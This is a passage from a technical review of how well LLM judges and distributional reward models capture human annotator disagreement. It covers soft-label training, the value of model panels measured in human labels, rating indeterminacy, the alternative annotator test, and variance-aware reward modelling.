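| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 | 14 |

A program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 points on these items, so it would beat the average language model in every row, but it would be useless for finding contested items. The small model's error of 9 points on HelpSteer2 may be low for a similar reason. It seems to have given middling estimates for everything, because its VarCorr on an ordinary sample of that dataset was 0.003. On hate speech and emotions, however, another small model trained on human labels had a higher VarCorr than the best language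 model on all four tasks.

The reasoning models in the table are DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards, using problems such as maths and coding where a program can check the answer. On the contested items, the reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons (18%). On ordinary samples, the results were mixed.

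Ordinary models did better when they reasoned first, so reasoning itself doesn't appear to be the cause. On four of the five tasks, the reasoning models also had lower average errors than ordinary models that answered directly. But they missed most of the benefit that ordinary models got from reasoning, and making them think for longer rarely helped.

To look for an explanation, the researchers read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages this pattern. That is plausible, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's reasoning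 models may behave differently.

Predicting who will disagree seems even harder. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people had rated for safety. They told GPT-4 how the ratings had been collected and asked which of two racial groups had found each conversation less safe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

### Training a judge on human distributions

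A developer with several human labels per item can train the judge itself to match them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, did this with two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their loss has two parts:

loss = α × KL(human shares, judge's probabilities) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the majority label

The KL part pulls the judge's token probabilities towards the human shares. The cross-entropy part keeps training stable, and the best results came with α at about 0.8. Because a few votes only roughly estimate the true shares, the method also shifts the human shares slightly during training, in whichever direction makes the judge's error largest. The judge then has to do reasonably well against every nearby distribution, not only the one from a handful of annotators.

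The table shows the KL divergence from the human shares, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, untrained | Qwen2.5, untrained | Qwen2.5, trained on majority labels | Qwen2.5, trained on human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (language inference) | 1.75 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI (language inference) | 1.16 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 2.82 | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
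| MT-Bench (preference pairs) | 2.48 | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The untrained judges did so badly mainly because they were overconfident. If people split 60 to 40 and a judge is 99.9% certain of the majority label, the divergence is about 2.1. Ordinary training on majority labels removed most of the divergence. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label then more than halved the rest on the two inference datasets, with almost no change in accuracy.

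The further gain on preference pairs was much smaller, probably in part because MT-Bench has few human votes per comparison. By Wang and colleagues' count, only 961 of its 1,814 comparisons have more than one human judgement, and a single vote can't show disagreement. A lower divergence also doesn't prove that a judge has learned which items are contested, because making it less confident about everything would lower the divergence too.

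### How many people is a panel of models worth?

Another approach is to poll different models and treat their verdicts as votes. One way to judge it is to ask how many human annotators would do equally well. Movva and colleagues made this comparison for a single model, GPT-4, and found that it did better than a typical rater but worse than the average of three. Its safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of the 112 raters who called a conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the typical rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters.

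Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, worked out an exact version for panels. Their 32 judges came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge gave one label for each of 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks, where every item has 100 human labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each item, take the share of judges who chose each label, subtract the share of people who chose it, square the differences and add them up. The average over all items is the panel's squared error, E.
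2. Now imagine replacing the judges with m people picked at random. If a share h of all people would choose a label, the share in this small group varies around h with a variance of h(1 − h)/m. Adding this up over all the labels gives an expected squared error of (1 − the sum of h²)/m.
3. Let J be the average of (1 − the sum of h²) over all items. The expected squared error of m people is then J/m.
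4. The panel does as well as m people when J/m = E, which means that m = J/E.

For an item on which people split 60 to 40, the sum of h² is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so one random person's label has an expected squared error of 0.48, and the average of five people's labels has 0.096. A panel that unanimously chooses the majority label has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. On this item, the panel is therefore as accurate as 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5 people, regardless of its size.

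| Task | J | Panel's squared error E | Human labels the panel is worth | Ceiling for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.454 | 0.197 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| SNLI | 0.340 | 0.091 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Likelier explanation | 0.166 | 0.048 | 3.45 | 3.66 |

Thirty-two models thus recovered the human distribution about as well as two to four random people would. There is a ceiling because the judges make similar errors. Let w be the average squared error of a single judge, and c the average product of two judges' errors, which is positive when they tend to miss the human shares in the same direction. Averaging k judges gives an expected squared error of:

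E = c + (w − c)/k

With people picked independently, c is zero, so the error keeps shrinking as more people are added. With models, only the second term shrinks, so the error can't fall below c and the panel can never be worth more than J/c people. The 32 judges had already reached about 94% to 96% of that limit. The published figures imply that a single judge was worth slightly more than one human label on average, and that the other 31 together added the equivalent of roughly one to two and a half human labels. The limit assumes that any new judges would resemble the existing ones.

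Correcting the panel's overall lean towards certain labels wouldn't help much, because that lean accounted for 11% of its squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on the third task. The rest came from errors that varied from item to item.

Li and colleagues' 32 judges have 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes by Kohli's measure, which is based only on whether judges miss the majority label. That is no more than Kohli's nine judges have. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gives 4.2 to 6.5 votes. It is higher because judges can be wrong in many different ways while their average is still far from the shares of human annotators who chose each label.

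Choosing judges carefully can matter more than adding more of them. On MNLI, the five most accurate judges were worth 2.1 human labels. Swapping two of them for models that were less accurate but made different mistakes raised this to about 2.5, more than all 32 judges together. But these panels were chosen and tested on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

These results apply to judges that each give a single verdict. The prompt asked for one word describing how the two sentences were related, not for a prediction of how people would label them, so a judge that could predict a 60 to 40 split among annotators had no way to report it. Asking all 32 models what share of people would choose each label might give a better estimate, but none of the studies described here tried this with the strongest models of 2026.

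The number also depends on the task. On 1,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 was worth only 1.5 human labels.

Giving models different personas may not reproduce the variety in human labels. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), two models, using four personas each, labelled groups of texts for disinformation narratives. The eight resulting judges largely agreed with one another, but their distribution of labels differed from the human one. In one setting, the panel found at most 26% of the groups that people had marked as outside the topic, even when one vote out of eight was enough. The paper suggests that people recognise different narratives because they have encountered different things outside the dataset, and that the model judges lack such individual experience.

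### Models that disagree on the same texts as people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a study of political texts, gives a more favourable picture. Nakamura, Tan and Yean repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. From each study they took 100 texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy or uses moral rhetoric. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered using a written codebook. The three researchers, all PhD students, applied the same codebook separately and didn't discuss difficult cases.

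They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With two labels, it equals the quantity that Li and colleagues average to get J.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
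| Alpha between models and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agreed | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagreed | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gini impurity among models when all three people agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini impurity among models when the people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In both groups of studies, the models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the three coders as on other texts. Errors by weaker models on difficult texts could explain part of this, since the 13 models varied widely in ability. But they wouldn't explain why most individual models' answers also varied more across prompts on these texts.

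Disagreement among models also predicted disagreement in a separate group of people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean recruited 165 crowdworkers who had no part in designing the research and gave them 20 texts from each study, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The crowdworkers' Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on the texts that divided the models and 0.10 higher on texts that had divided the three coders. These two figures aren't a fair comparison, because the researchers had picked texts at the extremes of model agreement.

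The researchers then tested whether the codebook was part of the problem. They rewrote the instructions for a question about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion rules and guidance for mixed cases. When the same three people relabelled the same texts, their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models also reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

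This experiment covers only one of the 14 studies. The three coders had written the new rules and already seen the texts, so their improvement may overstate the effect of the rules. The models' improvement is better evidence that the original instructions were unclear, because the models had no memory of the first round. It also fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about hateful posts.

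Nakamura, Tan and Yean conclude that ambiguity in the texts and the rules causes disagreement both among models and among people, and that a human label shouldn't automatically override a model's when the two differ. They propose using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The 32-judge study and the political science study can both be right, because they measure different things. Finding the items that divide people only requires models to disagree more on those items than on others. Recovering the human distribution requires the right shares. An invented example with three texts shows how far apart the two can be:

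| Text | People who answer yes | Models that answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |

Disagreement among these models ranks the texts in the correct order, so a developer could use it to find the most contested one. But on text 3, the models' disagreement implies a minority of 10%, when the actual figure is 40%. Over the three texts, J/E is 3.6, so the panel is worth 3.6 people, which is within the range Li and colleagues found for real panels.

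The real models in the political science study may have understated disagreement in a similar way. Their average Gini impurity on contested texts was 0.25, about what an 11 to 2 vote among 13 models would give. Three people who disagree about a yes-or-no question always split 2 to 1, which gives 0.44. The human figure is inflated because a text counted as contested only if its coders happened to split. Three labels are also too few to estimate the true share of people who would choose each answer, so the study can't show how well the models would recover those shares.

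An average also doesn't show how many contested texts the models would miss. A mean of 0.25 could come from a vote of about 11 to 2 on every contested text. It could also come from unanimous votes on half of them and almost even splits on the rest. A search based on model disagreement would then miss the first half.

The tasks differ as well. The political science coders applied a written codebook, so much of their disagreement was about how to apply rules that the models could also read. The ChaosNLI annotators used their own judgment about what follows from a given text, mostly on items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The human reference labels come from groups ranging from three PhD students to 100 crowdworkers. Li and colleagues have published their judges' votes, so other researchers could use ChaosNLI to test both abilities on the same items.

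A model's uncertainty can also differ from disagreement among people, since two people can disagree completely while each is sure of their answer. For most of the models in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was that the model answered "hard to say" while the annotator chose a side.

There is only weak evidence that models can even identify the preference pairs that annotators disagree on. GPT-4o's token probabilities and the stated shares in Ni and colleagues' study both had correlations below 0.3 with annotators' disagreement about which answer was better or more helpful. Neither study separated pairs with an ambiguous request from pairs on which annotators had different tastes, so the results don't show whether models anticipate disagreement about what a user meant better than disagreement about style.

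## How can a judge be tested when several ratings are acceptable?

Researchers can ask people to mark every rating they would accept, then check whether the judge accepts each rating about as often as people do. The usual test compares the judge's rating with the one most annotators chose. A judge can get a perfect score on that test without showing which items people disagreed on.

### Two judges with the same score

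In an invented example, ten annotators compare two answers to each of four requests, and two judges each give ten verdicts on every pair.

| Pair | Annotators who chose A | Judge 1's verdicts for A | Judge 2's verdicts for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 30% |

The majority labels are A, A, A and B. Both judges' most common verdicts match all four, so both have an accuracy of 100% and a kappa of 1. But Judge 1's shares are off by 25 percentage points on average and Judge 2's by only 7.5. A soft-label measure would separate them, and only Judge 2's verdicts would show a developer that pairs 3 and 4 are contested.

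Judge 1, which hides the disagreement, would again score higher if we measured agreement with a randomly chosen annotator, at 75% compared with about 71% for Judge 2.

### Marking every acceptable rating

Soft labels also leave something out, because a vote for one answer doesn't show whether the annotator would have accepted the other.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) present a framework for testing judges on items that a rater could reasonably rate in more than one way. They call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks use forced choice, which allows only one rating. Raters can instead mark every rating they consider acceptable, which gives a response set for each rater.

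In an invented example, ten people rate a chatbot's reply as toxic or not toxic. Under forced choice, four pick "toxic" and six pick "not toxic". Two of those six think "toxic" would also be a fair rating, while the four who picked "toxic" reject "not toxic". A developer can then combine the ratings in four ways, each with its own measures of agreement.

| What raters do | How the developer merges the ratings | Result for this reply | Measures of agreement with a judge |
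|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one rating | Most common choice | Not toxic | Hit rate (share of matching labels), kappa, alpha |
| Pick one rating | Share who picked each | Toxic 0.4, not toxic 0.6 | KL divergence and other distances between distributions |
| Mark all acceptable ratings | One set of acceptable ratings | Both | Coverage (whether the judge's rating is in the set) |
| Mark all acceptable ratings | Share who accept each | Toxic 0.6, not toxic 0.6 | Mean squared error |

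The shares in the last row can add up to more than 1 because a person can accept both ratings. To compare a judge with people, the developer also has the judge mark every acceptable rating. For each item, the developer squares the difference between the judge's share and the people's share for each rating and adds up the squares, then averages these sums over all items.

Asking raters to pick one rating, rather than every rating they accept, can change decisions based on the results. Suppose six of ten raters would accept "toxic" for a reply, but only four choose it when they must pick one rating. A filter is meant to block any reply that at least half of raters would accept as toxic. It should block this one, but a developer who saw only the forced choices would let it through. A judge that picks "toxic" in four of ten runs and never accepts both ratings would lead to the same mistake, even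 though it matches the forced-choice shares exactly.

More forced-choice votes wouldn't fix this. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of response sets can produce the same forced-choice shares. They also prove that forced-choice and response-set measures rank judges in the same order only under a condition that rarely holds in practice.

### How the measure changes which judge wins

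Guerdan and colleagues tested the framework on 11 rating tasks, including language inference and the factual consistency of summaries. Eight commercial models, among them GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as judges. Each rated every item ten times, both by picking one rating and by marking all acceptable ones.

The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They used one number, β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also accept the positive one. In the toxicity example, β is 2 out of 6, or about 0.33. They estimated β for each judge from its own two sets of ratings, then tried values for the humans across the same range. β varied widely between judges, from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries.

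The researchers then picked the best judge according to each measure and tested it on two tasks. The first was filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs as people would. The second was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a model's outputs that are fluent. Judges picked using the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those picked using the response-set measure.

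On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many outputs were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error of that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened even with human β set to zero, because the judges still differed in how often they accepted a second rating.

Soft labels protected against part of the problem. KL divergence, which depends on direction, was the best forced-choice measure when taken from the human shares to the judge's. It did almost as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Choosing a judge by a single-label measure, such as hit rate or kappa, led to worse choices even when β was small.

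A developer who already has forced-choice data can collect both kinds of rating for just 100 items and use them to estimate response sets for the rest. In the simulations, this worked nearly as well as collecting everything again. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend telling raters what to do when two ratings seem right, for example by adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option.

The main weakness is that the human data are simulated. The simulation uses one β for a whole task, but people would presumably accept a second rating more often on an ambiguous item than on a clear one. The 31% is therefore evidence that the choice of measure can matter a great deal, but not an estimate of how much it matters with real raters.

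### What people accept when they can mark several answers

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysian participants to judge whether answers to 107 prompts about topics such as language, religion and work were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, each from a different model, and three participants judged each answer.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one answer had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted it. Only 21 prompts had a single such answer, and one had none. For example, one prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business norms. A dataset that keeps only the top answer would treat the second as rejected.

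Keeping only the winner can also exaggerate its lead. Answers in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36 and those in C won 14. But a majority accepted A's answer on 79 prompts, B's on 80 and C's on 73. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

The 79% shows that people were willing to accept most answers, not that the prompts had rival readings with separate groups of supporters. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If every answer had that same chance of acceptance, independently of the others, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support.

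With a stricter rule, 23 prompts (21.5%) had at least two answers that all three participants accepted. Chance alone would give about 18%.

The study has other limits. Three people per prompt give a very rough majority, and Chua and colleagues selected the 20 participants for variety, so the sample doesn't represent Malaysia as a whole. The researchers wanted one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models sometimes wrote similar, cautious answers, and accepting two answers that give the same advice isn't a sign of pluralism. No participants made forced choices on the same prompts, so the researchers inferred what forced choice would hide without measuring it.

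The result still matters for testing judges because in 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one of the three answers. A standard test counts an error whenever a judge doesn't pick the majority's favourite, even though most people may have been happy with the judge's pick. The same may happen with requests that have two readings, since language-inference workers accepted nearly every real reading of an ambiguous sentence.

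### Who supplied the labels, and for which items

A judge's score also depends on whose labels the test uses. Jha found that some judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. For one of them, a developer could report 54% agreement with humans using the crowdworkers' labels, or 47% using the experts' labels.

Jha also checked whether the choice of annotators changes how models rank. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each annotator group was unanimous, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Yet in both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order under either group's labels.

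That stability is partly luck. Two of the MultiPref models were only 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. If the models were evenly spaced over the same range, a change of annotators would move at least one of ten models 86% of the time and at least one of 20 almost every time, though these figures are extrapolated from six models. Even a stable ranking wouldn't validate a judge, because opposite errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a model's average.

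The mix of clear and contested items also matters. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* groups conversation turns by how much the annotators agreed and reports how often a judge gave the winning label. The first column of figures appears to be the share of annotators who chose that label.

| Agreement among five annotators | Annotators | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
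|---|---|---|---|
| Two chose the winning label | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four did | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five did | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The yes-or-no judge was right 93% of the time on unanimous turns and about 76% of the time on the most divided ones. Removing contested items from a test set before validating a judge will therefore make the judge look more accurate than it will be in use.

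The paper concludes that human disagreement is a good measure of an item's difficulty, but some of the judge's drop on divided items would happen with any judge, since even a typical annotator often misses the winning label on them. On the five-point scale, the judge was furthest behind the annotators on unanimous turns, by 37 points, compared with 13 points on the most divided ones. The yes-or-no judge's higher figures aren't comparable with the annotators' figures, because a judge with only two options will match more often by chance.

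### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would have done. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the person left out.
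2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the judge's share is still significantly higher, the judge beats that annotator.
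4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset made up of preference pairs. It was also small, with 120 comparisons and about two experts on each.

Calderon and colleagues ask whether the judge is closer to the annotators' collective distribution than an individual annotator is. But they prove that, when the test counts matching labels, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score. Suppose five annotators split 4 to 1 on every item. A judge that always sides with the four matches the remaining annotators at least as often as the one left out does, so its average score is 1. A judge that gives the minority label a fifth of the time, as a random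 annotator would, scores 0.84, even though it reproduces the annotators' disagreement better.

In one of the datasets, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. Mistral 7B passed the test because it also gave mostly fives. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass too, and they suggest giving rarer labels more weight.

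High disagreement usually makes the test harder to pass, because when the remaining annotators are inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the person left out is closer to them. A failed test could therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the annotators are divided. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items that a single annotator flags. They also call for separate methods to test whether a judge can represent a range of opinions.

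The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by replacing one human label per item with the judge's and checking how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If people's alpha is 0.4, for example, it may fall to 0.34. With 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. In many of these cases, adding the judge raised agreement, but a judge that never dissents would also raise it.

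Omar and colleagues say that their test covers only the signal that annotators share, and that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. They propose running the test separately within each group when the data include group membership. That would help if ratings differ between experts and crowdworkers, or between people of different ages. But the annotators who expected a terminal from the PostgreSQL request may have nothing else in common, in which case no group label would identify them.

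## How can a reward model represent divided opinion?

Distributional reward models can represent divided opinion by predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. Unlike ordinary reward models, they are somewhat better than chance at identifying the preference pairs that divide annotators. But the spread is hard to learn from pairwise choices alone, and it doesn't show why people disagree.

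### When annotators judge by different criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income or the criterion they applied. For the PostgreSQL request, hidden context includes each annotator's interpretation, because the model receives only the request, the two answers and the vote.

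Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply about the grant leaves 80% of customers 1 point worse off and the other 20% 10 points better off. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 points, so the reply does more good than harm. But 80% of customers vote against it, so an ordinary reward model gives it the lower score.

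Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average probability of beating another answer. This matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others. No method can always recover the average benefit from pairwise choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

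### Two ways to predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two designs. The first predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and treats people's scores as a bell curve with that centre and width. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training lowers −log P for the answer the annotator chose.

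The second design is categorical and predicts a probability for each score in a fixed set. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A has the higher score, plus half the probability that the scores are equal. The loss is again −log of the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one.

They tested both designs on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the criterion for each pair. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers' mean scores. A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from the spread around each mean. For the mean-and-variance design, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53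 on both together. For the categorical design, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both designs had their lowest r² when the criteria were mixed, but the figures differ so much between designs that a single r² means little without a comparison.

The predicted spread can also change which answer scores higher. The researchers compared a safe and a harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. They scored each answer by either the mean or the 1st percentile of its distribution. The 1st percentile is a cautious choice because it penalises answers with a wide spread.

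| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread made the results worse until the researchers used the spread in the score. The cautious score works here because a harmful answer can be very helpful by one criterion and very bad by the other, which gives it a wide spread. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the method's developers said its main use is detecting hidden context, since a high variance is a reason to look more carefully at the data.

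### How well a spread identifies divided pairs

The dataset from Anthropic had two known criteria. Ordinary preference data are harder to model because annotators can disagree over length, format, refusals or the meaning of the request. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether the models could identify the pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed.

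Their mean-and-variance model uses more of each vote than the earlier design. It divides the difference between two answers' scores into five ranges:

- Above 1.5, A is significantly better.
- Between 0.5 and 1.5, A is slightly better.
- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the answers tie.
- The two ranges below −0.5 mean the same for B.

The difference follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ is included because someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other too. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called a tie. The area under the curve in each range gives the predicted share of annotators for each of the five labels, and training lowers the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares. To find divided pairs, the researchers calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) and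 tune λ on separate data. The result is low when the means are close together, the spreads are wide, or both.

Their other model is a classifier for HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5. It predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating, and they also train it with KL divergence. They measure disagreement by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.09 if the model predicts that 30% of annotators would give a 1 and 30% a 5, but it is 0 if the model predicts that half would give a 2 and half a 4, so the measure detects only extreme splits.

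The table compares the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. AUROC again measures how well a model picks out the diverging pairs, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Accuracy is how often the model favours the same answer as an individual annotator.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
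| Mean and variance, earlier design | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, five labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues call the distributional models effective at detecting divergent pairs, but even the best detection is modest. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pairs diverge, as in HelpSteer2, and a developer uses the rating classifier to catch half of them. If its disagreement scores follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of pair, the developer would have to flag about 345 pairs, of which only 120 (35%) would diverge, compared with 24% of pairs picked at random.

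The test sets are also small. With about 120 diverging pairs among 500, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. On HelpSteer2, the two mean-and-variance models scored 0.58 and 0.57, a gap well within that margin, so the clear benefit of the five labels there was more accurate prediction of the preferred answer.

The classifier may do better partly because its training data include several people's ratings of the same answer, which show the spread directly. But ratings also differ when one annotator is stricter than another. If a strict annotator rates two answers 2 and 1, and a lenient one rates them 5 and 4, the ratings are far apart even though both annotators prefer the first answer.

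### Why pairwise choices leave the spread open

The share of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the answers' mean scores divided by their combined spread. A gap of 1 with a spread of 2 gives Φ(0.5), or 69% preferring A, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 4. If the data record only which answer won, more votes can't distinguish the two cases.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the same holds for a whole reward model, and that adding a constant to every mean doesn't change any predicted choice either. In practice the votes determine the scores even less, because annotators compare only answers to the same request. The votes can't be used to tell whether the spread for the PostgreSQL request is wider than the spread for a request about hot pot. The r² of Siththaranjan and colleagues avoids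 one part of the problem because it is a ratio of variances, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

Recording how strongly people prefer an answer helps. With the cut-offs from Zhang and colleagues' model, the two 69% cases predict different labels:

| Label | Gap 1, spread 2 | Gap 2, spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 40% | 55% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 10% |
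| Tie | 17% | 9% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 8% |
| B significantly better | 11% | 19% |

In the second case, more people hold strong views on both sides and fewer choose a tie. The fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 give the scale a unit, which a plain choice between A and B lacks. This works only if "significantly better" means about the same to every annotator and for every request.

### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

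Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels to individual answers. The labels, called anchors, record whether an answer's quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding positions on a standard bell curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. The answer's standard deviation s and mean r are then:

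s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 16% above the high one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the shares for another answer are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0, but its spread is 2. People choosing between the two answers would split evenly, and their votes would not show that opinions about the second answer vary more.

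Training combines the loss on annotators' vote shares with a second loss on the anchor labels. On RewardBench, a model trained on MultiPref this way scored between 78% and 82%, depending on where the anchors came from. A mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73%, and Bradley-Terry models scored 72% with soft labels and 76% with majority labels. But on the preference part of PPE, another benchmark for reward models, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the Bradley-Terry model with soft labels.

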